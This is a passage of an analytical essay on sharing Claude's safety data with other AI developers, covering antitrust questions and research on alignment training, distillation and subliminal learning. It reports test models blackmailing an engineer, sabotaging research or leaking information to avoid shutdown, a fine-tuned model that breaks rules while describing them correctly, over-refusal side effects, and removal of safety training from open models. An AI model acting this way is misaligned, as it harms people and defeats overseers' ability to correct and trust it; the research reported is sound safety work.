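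That fear became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the maker of Grok. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, but OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

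An agreement to share refusals would be much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow AI development. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements that restrict what companies produce, as a slowdown would. Sharing refusals gives each member better data and leaves it free to release models as fast as it likes. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find considerable benefits to competition.

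The risk comes from what else the members agree to. Suppose five companies pool 500,000 refusals, agree not to give them to outsiders, and agree to keep their output-use restrictions for three years. A small developer could claim that the five had agreed to shut it out, since it could neither join the pool nor use their models to write a substitute. If the companies instead agreed that all their chatbots would refuse the same medical questions, a subscriber who wanted a more forthcoming chatbot could complain, much as the September plaintiffs do, that the companies had stopped competing over something she pays for.

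Patent pools offer a possible model for avoiding this. In 1997 the US Justice Department reviewed a plan to pool the patents needed for MPEG-2, a video compression standard, and said it did not intend to challenge the plan. An independent expert decided which patents belonged in the pool, anyone could take a licence on the same terms, and each owner remained free to license its patents separately. A safety pool could copy all three features. An outside reviewer would check that each file really was safety data, a start-up could have the files on the same terms as Google, and OpenAI could publish its own contribution whenever it wanted. But access would then hardly be limited to members, and the companies might as well publish the data.

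The Justice Department still offers such reviews, and Felstead suggests that AI companies ask for them. A 1984 law, since broadened, guarantees that courts judge registered joint research under the rule of reason and limits the damages if the research is found unlawful, but the law doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. There is little general guidance, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update.

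Experts disagree about whether the companies need more than that. Schnabel and Crane support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). Miller thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement between AI companies to slow down for safety needs special protection or fits within existing law.

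The government has been unsympathetic to the larger request. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust protection at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called their request "moat-digging", meaning trying to keep smaller competitors out. Both were reacting to a coordinated slowdown, but a pool that only the largest companies could join would invite the same accusation.

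None of this is a reason for a company to hold back its own data. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the September plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down for safety, and object only to an agreement. A company that publishes a dataset on its own initiative has made no agreement with its rivals. OpenAI released IH-Challenge without a waiver, and Anthropic could do the same with Claude's refusals.

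## Does safety data from one model make another model safer?

Whether Anthropic exempts Claude's refusals or publishes them, the public benefits only if training on them makes other developers' models safer. The most detailed evidence that model-written data improves a model's conduct comes from Anthropic, but it trained Claude on Claude's own writing. Researchers have since tried similar data on models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Zhipu, with mixed results.

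### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model reading a company's email learns that a man is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude out of this. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

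The team first had Claude generate about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, with the assistant rejecting the unethical option in every one. Training on them only lowered the rate to 15%. The team then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within society's rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in each example, but it also explained why. In one, an assistant that could alter some performance figures explains that this would falsify the records, and decides to object to the unfair metric through the proper channels. Training on examples like these lowered the rate to about 3%.

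A model that has practised on near copies of a test may do well on the test and badly elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The team therefore built a dataset of advice dialogues that looked nothing like the tests. In these the user has the ethical problem, and the assistant only gives advice. The team made them in six steps:

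1. Divide Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate a first answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

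| New training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios showing the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Test-like scenarios with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice dialogues | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice dialogues worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit came from the last step. When the team left out step 6, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no new training. Leaving out step 4 gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error.

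Supporters of an exemption can point to that 19% as evidence that mediocre answers teach a model very little, so developers need a skilled model to write the answers. But the model that wrote them in these experiments was Claude Sonnet 4, which itself misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Anthropic chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to misbehave this way. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and the best open-weight models have probably overtaken it since. The improvement came from showing Sonnet 4 the relevant part of the constitution and having it try again. Any developer can do the same with a DeepSeek model and Anthropic's constitution, which is free.

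Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching values by training a base model, one that had not yet learned to chat, on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AIs. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large, well-made collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many showed an AI setting a boundary or staying calm in an awkward conversation. Adding about 12,000 of the stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. The benefits of the documents lasted through a round of reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, although that round also rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction.

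In a smaller result, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude, apparently because it had come to associate some of its safety training with a character called Claude. A rival that trains its assistant on stories about Claude may therefore teach it more about Claude than about how to behave. The rival could easily change the names, but Kutasov and colleagues also caution that other companies' base models may respond differently, and they ask other labs to repeat the work.

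### Models trained from scratch

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the same idea outside the frontier companies. The team, mostly from Geodesic Research in Cambridge, suspected that a model learns how AIs behave from what people write about AI, much of which is about machines that lie and seize power. To test this, they trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text, and a second on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus model-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents described AIs misbehaving in one case and resisting the temptation to misbehave in the other.

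The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives results for the 2,671 questions that the team drew from articles, podcasts and essays about AI safety. The last column shows results for models that had chat training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

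| Training text | Misaligned answers before chat training | Misaligned answers after chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that misbehave | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that behave well | 9% | 9% |

The model did just as well on the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook that the team had kept out of the documents. On those, the documents about good AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. This suggests that the model didn't do well on the first set only because it had seen the answers, even though the team had written the documents around those questions.

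In the third row, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs unexpectedly did better after chat training than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate after chat training was above 42%. The effect of a dataset may therefore depend on when a developer uses it, which a licence or an exemption can't control.

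The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to OLMo 2, an open model of similar size from Ai2. With the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2 gave misaligned answers 8% of the time, slightly less often than the model trained on the special documents. The comparison isn't even, because Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 on far more text, but it shows that a developer can reach a similar score through ordinary training. The documents greatly improved a weakly trained model but might do much less for a commercial one.

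In this study, fiction worked much less well than short, dense documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The team tried two collections of stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to add a kindly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huck in *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic had good results with stories, but it was training much larger models. Tice and colleagues think that fiction may spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that their models may have been too small to learn the intended behavior from stories. A small developer who copied Anthropic's method could therefore get worse results.

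### Who wrote Geodesic's documents

Tice and colleagues used a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the test questions, but weaker models wrote the documents based on them. The team lists four open-weight models from Ai2, Nvidia and ServiceNow, and two cheap commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The six wrote almost 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens. In an appendix, the team names only the two commercial models and gives a cost of roughly $500 for about a billion tokens. The appendix probably describes an earlier, smaller batch, so it is unclear how much of the final collection each model wrote.

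The team has released the documents to other researchers, but clear licence terms are hard to find. Whatever the licence, two of the models that wrote the documents have terms restricting the use of their outputs. A research model of 6.9 billion parameters hardly competes with GPT or Gemini, but a company might want to train a commercial chatbot on the same documents. The Japanese team, which rejects any dataset made with the help of GPT or Claude, would have to reject all of them.

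Geodesic has also posted a batch of 50 stories, named teaching-claude-why after Anthropic's report. It looks like a trial run, and its licence and author are unclear.

### Claude's text in other companies' models

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, came closest to testing what an exemption would allow. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice dialogues and stories based on Claude's constitution, using a version of Anthropic's pipeline, and filtered out text that mentioned Claude or Anthropic. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models on this corpus. None had more than 8 billion parameters.

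They didn't retrain the whole of each model. They froze its parameters and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model's behaviour. If W is one of the model's large tables of parameters, the adapter replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. Lowet and Kurzeja also had Claude write a second corpus in the same way, based on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral guidance. They trained another adapter on that and subtracted it from the first:

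W + α(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

Here B₁A₁ comes from the constitution corpus, B₂A₂ comes from the careful-work corpus, and α sets the strength. The two corpora share Claude's style and format, so the subtraction should cancel those and leave mostly the values.

The main results are for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Attacks spread over several messages failed about 15 percentage points more often with the constitution adapter and about 30 points more often with the subtracted version, even though the corpus contained no harmful requests. In simulated office work, where the model could leak embarrassing information to avoid being shut down, the leaks almost stopped. But the subtracted version also made the model refuse harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often and made it somewhat worse at coding and tool use. The effects on the other three developers' models were somewhat smaller and less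 consistent.

The careful-work adapter, used alone, made the Qwen model easier to attack. So training on text from a safe model doesn't necessarily make a student model safer. The result also somewhat supports the argument that a rival who copies only Claude's skills ends up with a less safe model.

Training on examples adds something that Claude's constitution doesn't provide by itself. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested pasting a summary of the constitution into the instructions at the start of each conversation, which any developer can already do for free. This worked about as well as the adapters against short attacks. When they put long passages from old books between the instructions and the attack, it did worse than giving no instructions, while the adapters remained effective. The instructions also had no significant effect on a broader set of misalignment tests.

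Before they turned to advice and stories, Lowet and Kurzeja trained on harmful requests that a model had refused, contrasted with attacks that had succeeded. The results carried over poorly to new kinds of attack. Kutasov and colleagues also got little benefit from examples that showed the right action without much explanation. Refusal demonstrations would be the easiest data to exempt, but they may also be the least useful unless they include the reasons for refusing. A corpus that teaches values seems to help more.

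Lowet and Kurzeja show that Claude's text can make a Qwen model safer. They didn't have an open-weight model such as DeepSeek write a corpus with the same pipeline, so they can't say whether its text would have worked less well, which is the central question for an exemption. Claude models also graded most of the safety tests and might have scored the student model too highly because it had learned to sound like Claude, although the researchers checked some of the grading by hand. Lowet was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the work isn't fully independent of the company. They plan to publish both corpora once a journal or conference accepts the paper, which would let other researchers run the missing comparison.

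### Failures and side effects

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and chat training, where a developer would normally use documents about values. The team invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships and can either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was later no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

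Next they changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that the cheapest crew won even though the charter favoured another. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still stated the charter's rules correctly and ranked them above profit, so a tester who only talked to it would have noticed nothing wrong.

This could happen by accident. Suppose a lender trains a chatbot on a good corpus for teaching values, then fine-tunes it on 8,000 transcripts of its best salespeople. If the salespeople pushed an unsuitable loan in 160 of them, the chatbot might learn to do the same while still giving excellent answers to questions about honesty.

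Baines and colleagues also checked whether a model follows rules that it has read about but not practised. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. With the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without them. One of Google's Gemma models followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. These are real gains, but a hospital wouldn't be satisfied with an agent that follows half of its unpractised rules about patient records. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

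The invented charter may exaggerate the problem, because a model has no prior disposition to follow rules about ship crews, while its training data includes a lot of text about why people shouldn't lie. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once, and they expect that frontier companies have better methods than the public ones they used.

OpenAI tested the same approach in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to Geodesic's study. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on realistic tests of chat and agent work. This is discouraging because developers of commercial models now do a lot of reasoning training. A Google study was more encouraging. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026)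 found that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on chats instilled good traits that held up in situations unlike the training data.

Training on a constitution can introduce new faults too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes character training on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The original model gave subtly misaligned answers 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning on a constitution, the rate rose to between 15% and 40.5%, depending on the form of the rules. Some of those answers were politically sensitive. None of the models resorted to blackmail, but two of the trained versions forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a test where the original declined to.

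*Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model may recognise stories about virtuous AIs as fabricated, since nothing else it has read refers to them, and may come to distrust the people who made them. If this is right, it is as much a problem for Anthropic's own training as for a rival's.

### What later training removes

Safety training has to last when a developer or its customers train the model further. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, about 730 million tokens in all, and the models' rates of misaligned answers hardly changed. This is reassuring for a start-up that wants to make a safe model better at code. But they also cite many earlier studies in which further training weakened a model's safeguards, sometimes when the new data was harmless.

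Bad data easily undid the earlier training. The team fine-tuned each model separately on three sets of poor advice, about medicine, investing and extreme sports. Each set led every model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the model trained on text about good AIs was no more resistant than the rest. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, that model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world and recommended absolute censorship.

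People also deliberately remove safety training from open-weight models and post the results for download. Lowet and Kurzeja used one of these, a version of Qwen without its refusals, to attack the models they were testing. Their own adapters offer no protection against deliberate removal, because anyone who runs the model can leave the adapter out. An exemption would therefore do little against someone who wants a harmful chatbot, but it could help the customers of a developer who wants a safe one and keeps control of the model, for example by running it on its own servers.

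### Missing data or missing will

Open-weight models did much worse than proprietary ones in the safety tests for robotic health attendants. An exemption would narrow that gap only if the developers of open-weight models want better safety data and can't get it.

Some developers plainly have priorities other than safety. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused were ignoring its terms anyway, so they could have asked Claude for refusals and advice dialogues, but they mostly asked for coding and reasoning. An exemption would not have changed what they took.

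Writing the data isn't expensive either. At the price Geodesic paid, 3 million tokens of advice dialogues would cost $1.50. Anthropic's six steps need several drafts and a better model, but even at a thousand times that price, the dialogues would cost only $1,500. It costs more to work out what the data should contain and to test whether it worked. Kutasov and colleagues have published much of the answer to the first question, and an exemption wouldn't help with testing.

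Frontier rivals don't seem to be short of data either. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits, and reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. OpenAI did this without Claude's help, and Google can use Gemini to write its training stories.

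Small developers with good intentions can more plausibly claim that they lack good safety data. When Tice and colleagues trained their best model for chat, its rate of misaligned answers rose slightly in some settings. They attribute this to the public safety datasets they used, which mostly cover toxic content and dangerous requests and contain little about deception or power-seeking. They call for open datasets on those subjects. The Swiss team behind Apertus also complained about the quality of refusals in public data. Neither team could find good enough existing data, but both could generate text with open-weight models.

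An exemption helps such a team only to the extent that Claude's data works better than the best substitute. In a hypothetical example, a start-up's chatbot misbehaves in 20% of tests. Training it on dialogues from an open-weight model lowers the rate to 6%, and training it on Claude's dialogues instead lowers the rate to 4%. Claude's data reduces misbehaviour by 16 percentage points, but the exemption accounts for only 2 of them. If the open-weight model's dialogues had lowered the rate only to 15%, the exemption would account for 11 points.

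Researchers could measure fairly inexpensively how much it matters which model writes the data. They would run Anthropic's six steps several times with the same constitution and scenarios, using Claude as the writer in one run, a DeepSeek model in another, and gpt-oss in a third. They would then train identical copies of a small model on each dataset, put every copy through a further round of ordinary fine-tuning, and have people or an unrelated model grade the results. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, but Anthropic could commission it without changing its terms.

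## How much capability passes along with safety data?

A frontier company could easily accept an exemption if its rivals learned only good conduct from its data, but it would object if Claude's refusals and advice dialogues also made a rival's chatbot better at mathematics or programming. How much capability leaks depends on what the data contains and which model is trained on it.

### What a student can pick up

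Facts are the most obvious thing a student model can copy from safety data. When Claude helps a woman decide whether to tell her brother about their father's will, it may mention who can witness a will, and a student trained on the answer may remember this. But refusals contain few useful facts, and even advice dialogues would teach them slowly, because the student learns only the facts that happen to come up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, points out that OpenAI's small "mini" models, which learned from its larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

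Habits of reasoning transfer better. A reasoning trace shows a student model how to split up a problem, check a step and go back after a mistake, which are useful skills in any subject. A model that learns to reread a nurse's message for a clue it missed might also reread a geometry problem.

Training on agent transcripts also teaches a model how to use tools, including which command to run and what to do when it fails. In the example about freeing disk space, the agent's caution depended on its knowledge of system administration, so a model trained on the transcript could hardly learn one without the other.

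Judgements carry much less information. A label that marks answer B as better than answer A holds at most one bit, so 20,000 labels would fit into 2,500 bytes, about a page of text. But labels can still change how a model behaves. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined the preference data used to train Ai2's Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2026). Training on that data raised Olmo's general capabilities, but it also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as ones that presented dangerous instructions as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

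Olmo's preference data covers far more than safety, so the gain doesn't show what effect safety labels alone would have. The closest evidence is from OpenAI's IH-Challenge, where training a model on scores from a program didn't make it better at science or mathematics.

Under some conditions, a student model can also acquire traits that no reader could find in its training text. The evidence on reasoning traces is more directly useful to a company choosing what to share.

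### Two sets of a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how little data it takes to train a good reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions, across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

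The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME is a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH500 is a broader set of contest problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. The three trained versions had the same limit on reasoning length.

| Training data for the Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
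| 1,000 traces at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen traces | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 traces | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

AIME has only 30 problems. Training on the chosen traces raised the student's score from 8 correct answers to 15. The Gemini model that wrote the traces got 18. The student reached 17 when the team extended its reasoning by inserting "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

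By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the chosen traces reached the right answer, so the student can't have gained much by memorising solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the traces only activated the ability. If so, less of the skill came from Gemini than the scores suggest, but a rival still benefits from training on such traces if its model then solves twice as many problems.

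*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) criticises a different claim about s1, that the model does better the longer it thinks. That pattern came mainly from cutting the model's thinking short at the low end, and it also appeared in models that had never trained on distilled traces. The criticism doesn't affect the jump from 8 problems to 15.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same method to safety. The team gathered about 41,000 distinct harmful requests from 18 existing sources and had DeepSeek-R1 reason through each one with a written safety policy provided. GPT-4o graded the reasoning traces and answers, and 2,368 examples got full marks. The team chose 1,000 of them and trained five models on these, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models' average score on four safety tests rose from 54% to 94%, while their average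 on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. The largest model's reasoning score rose by 1.3 points, and the worst drop was 3.0 points.

This result is weak evidence that safety reasoning passes along no capability, because all five students had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the safety examples. DeepSeek had made the students by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, so another thousand could hardly teach them anything new about how R1 reasons. A fair test would take a student never trained on R1's traces and measure its mathematical ability before and after training on the safety examples. Until somebody publishes one, s1 is the better guide to what such a student might gain, though its traces were about mathematics and science.

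A result in *STAR-1* hints that some capability passes along with safety data. The trained models refused too many innocent requests, so the team added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, again with R1's reasoning. The average reasoning score of two models rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. A change that small may be noise, but if it is real, the harmless examples in a careful refusal dataset pass along more capability than the harmful ones, perhaps because the teacher model has to solve the user's problem when the request is harmless.

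Wang and colleagues also tried removing the reasoning traces and keeping only the final answers. This worked better for three ordinary chat models, which don't write a trace before they answer. Their safety scores rose by 14.3 points on average, compared with 10.7 points with the traces included. A frontier company could therefore give such models better safety data by withholding its traces. But three reasoning models scored 18.5 points lower on average without the traces than with them, though the gap was 36 points for the smallest and only 5 for the largest.

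Both datasets had 1,000 examples, so a limit on size would not have distinguished them. The choice of examples also affected s1's results more than the number did. The student solved 11 AIME problems after training on a random thousand traces, 15 after training on the chosen thousand and 16 after training on the full 59,000. If a company had limited each customer to 1,000 traces, on the theory that so few could do no harm, the s1 team's student would still have solved all but one of the problems it solved with the full set.

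(Google seems to have drawn its own conclusion. Gemini used to show its reasoning to users, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason it stopped.)

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats.

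Cloud and colleagues found that this hidden transfer of traits failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, a GPT-4.1 teacher's preference for owls didn't pass to a Qwen student. If the transfer worked between any two models, no one could check a safety dataset for leakage by reading it.

They explained this with a mathematical argument, which is short in simplified form. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and fine-tuning on cats then shifts the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. One step of training the student to match that output moves the student's parameters by roughly

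ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own shift is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompt was a list of numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a skill can pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. The team trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from about 27% to over 95%. The teacher then answered 11,000 everyday requests, and the team filtered out anything about counting or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, was trained on those answers and counted correctly 44.1% of the time. Another copy, trained on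 an ordinary Qwen model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 26.6%. When the team restricted which parts of the teacher and student could change in training, the student reached 59.8%.

The letter-counting skill did not pass to a different company's model. Dubiński and colleagues trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on the teacher's answers, and its accuracy stayed at its starting level of just under 10%. Nemotron could learn the task, because it reached 80.9% when the team trained it directly. Even between copies of one model, a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, passed only if the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. A company that buys Claude's answers normally gets only the text, without those probabilities.

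Later studies disagree about how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between Qwen and Ai2's OLMo, in both directions, and found no transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but usually very little. They trained thousands of students, most of them tiny, and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had read their training text in a different order, 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Strong transfer between such models was rare, though one student gained 61 points, and the strongest cases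 tended to follow long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. A Qwen student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it was given none. The effect vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the parameters of a different model, so it isn't settled whether the effect survives full training.

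These results are mostly reassuring for data that passes from Anthropic to another company. Claude and Qwen have different starting points, so a Qwen model trained on Claude's refusals probably won't pick up hidden programming skill from them. But preferences may still pass through advice dialogues, because these are prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

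Traits pass through the hidden channel most easily when the teacher and student are the same model. A start-up that obeys Anthropic's terms may well have Qwen write its refusals and then train a copy of Qwen on them. That student is much more likely to inherit a hidden fault from its teacher than one trained on data from Claude, so the ban may increase this risk.

This is consistent with Anthropic's September finding that distilling a frontier model on mostly harmless subjects moved a student model closer to dangerous capabilities. A student that learns to reason better about chemistry homework will also reason better about other chemistry, without any hidden signal. Capability is more likely to pass between companies through ordinary skills like this than through hidden signals, and people can at least look for those skills in the data.

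### Comparing the volumes

Anthropic's advice dialogues came to 3 million tokens. The three Chinese developers it accused in February had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange was 1,000 tokens long, that is 16 billion tokens, or about 5,000 times as many.

The assumed 1,000 tokens is probably too low for long sessions of coding and tool use. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, guessed 10,000 to 25,000. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

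| Data | Tokens | Multiple of the advice dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advice dialogues | 3 million | 1 |
| s1's 1,000 traces, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each | 5 million | About 2 |
| Distillation of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 billion | About 1,300 |
| February campaigns, at 1,000 tokens per exchange | 16 billion | About 5,300 |
| February campaigns, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange | 160 to 400 billion | About 53,000 to 133,000 |

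The comparison shows that effective safety training needs only a tiny fraction of the data the campaigns took. A customer who wants 3 million tokens of advice is plainly not copying Claude wholesale. If a customer wants 10 billion tokens and says they are for safety, they should explain why they need so many.

The table can't show that a small dataset is harmless, because it counts a token of family advice the same as a token of worked algebra, though they teach very different things. The s1 dataset, in the second row, nearly doubled a model's score in a mathematics contest, yet it would be less than twice the size of the advice dialogues, assuming 5,000 tokens per trace. That is the average for R1's data, which had 4 billion tokens across 800,000 examples.

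### How much has distillation helped Chinese developers?

Capability that leaks through safety data matters less if even large-scale distillation does little for a rival. Anthropic and the US security agencies credit distillation with much of the Chinese developers' recent progress. Several outsiders who build or measure models think this overstates its effect.

Lambert responded to Anthropic's accusations in February. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but conceded that the tokens Moonshot and MiniMax had taken could "meaningfully improve" theirs. He based this on his work on Olmo 3, which was trained with a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens; he considered ten times as much reasonable. Still, he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, and working out why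 takes research. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than from Claude's outputs.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues similarly that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. It adds that Chinese developers could hire experts to write such data, but prefer to generate it with a model because that is much cheaper. Zyphra also distils other models, so the researcher has some interest in making distillation sound ordinary.

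In April, Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up for a large gap in spending on computing. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence was patchy. Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved a vast amount of computing when measured on one mathematics test, but cut the computing needed only several-fold when measured on GPQA. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time, but mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests.

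Lambert and Epoch both think that tens of billions of tokens from Claude would help a rival, and both say that the rival must still do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that the help would save a measurable number of months, while Epoch estimates a saving in computing power. Both can be right, because a developer could save a lot of money and still release its next model in the same month.

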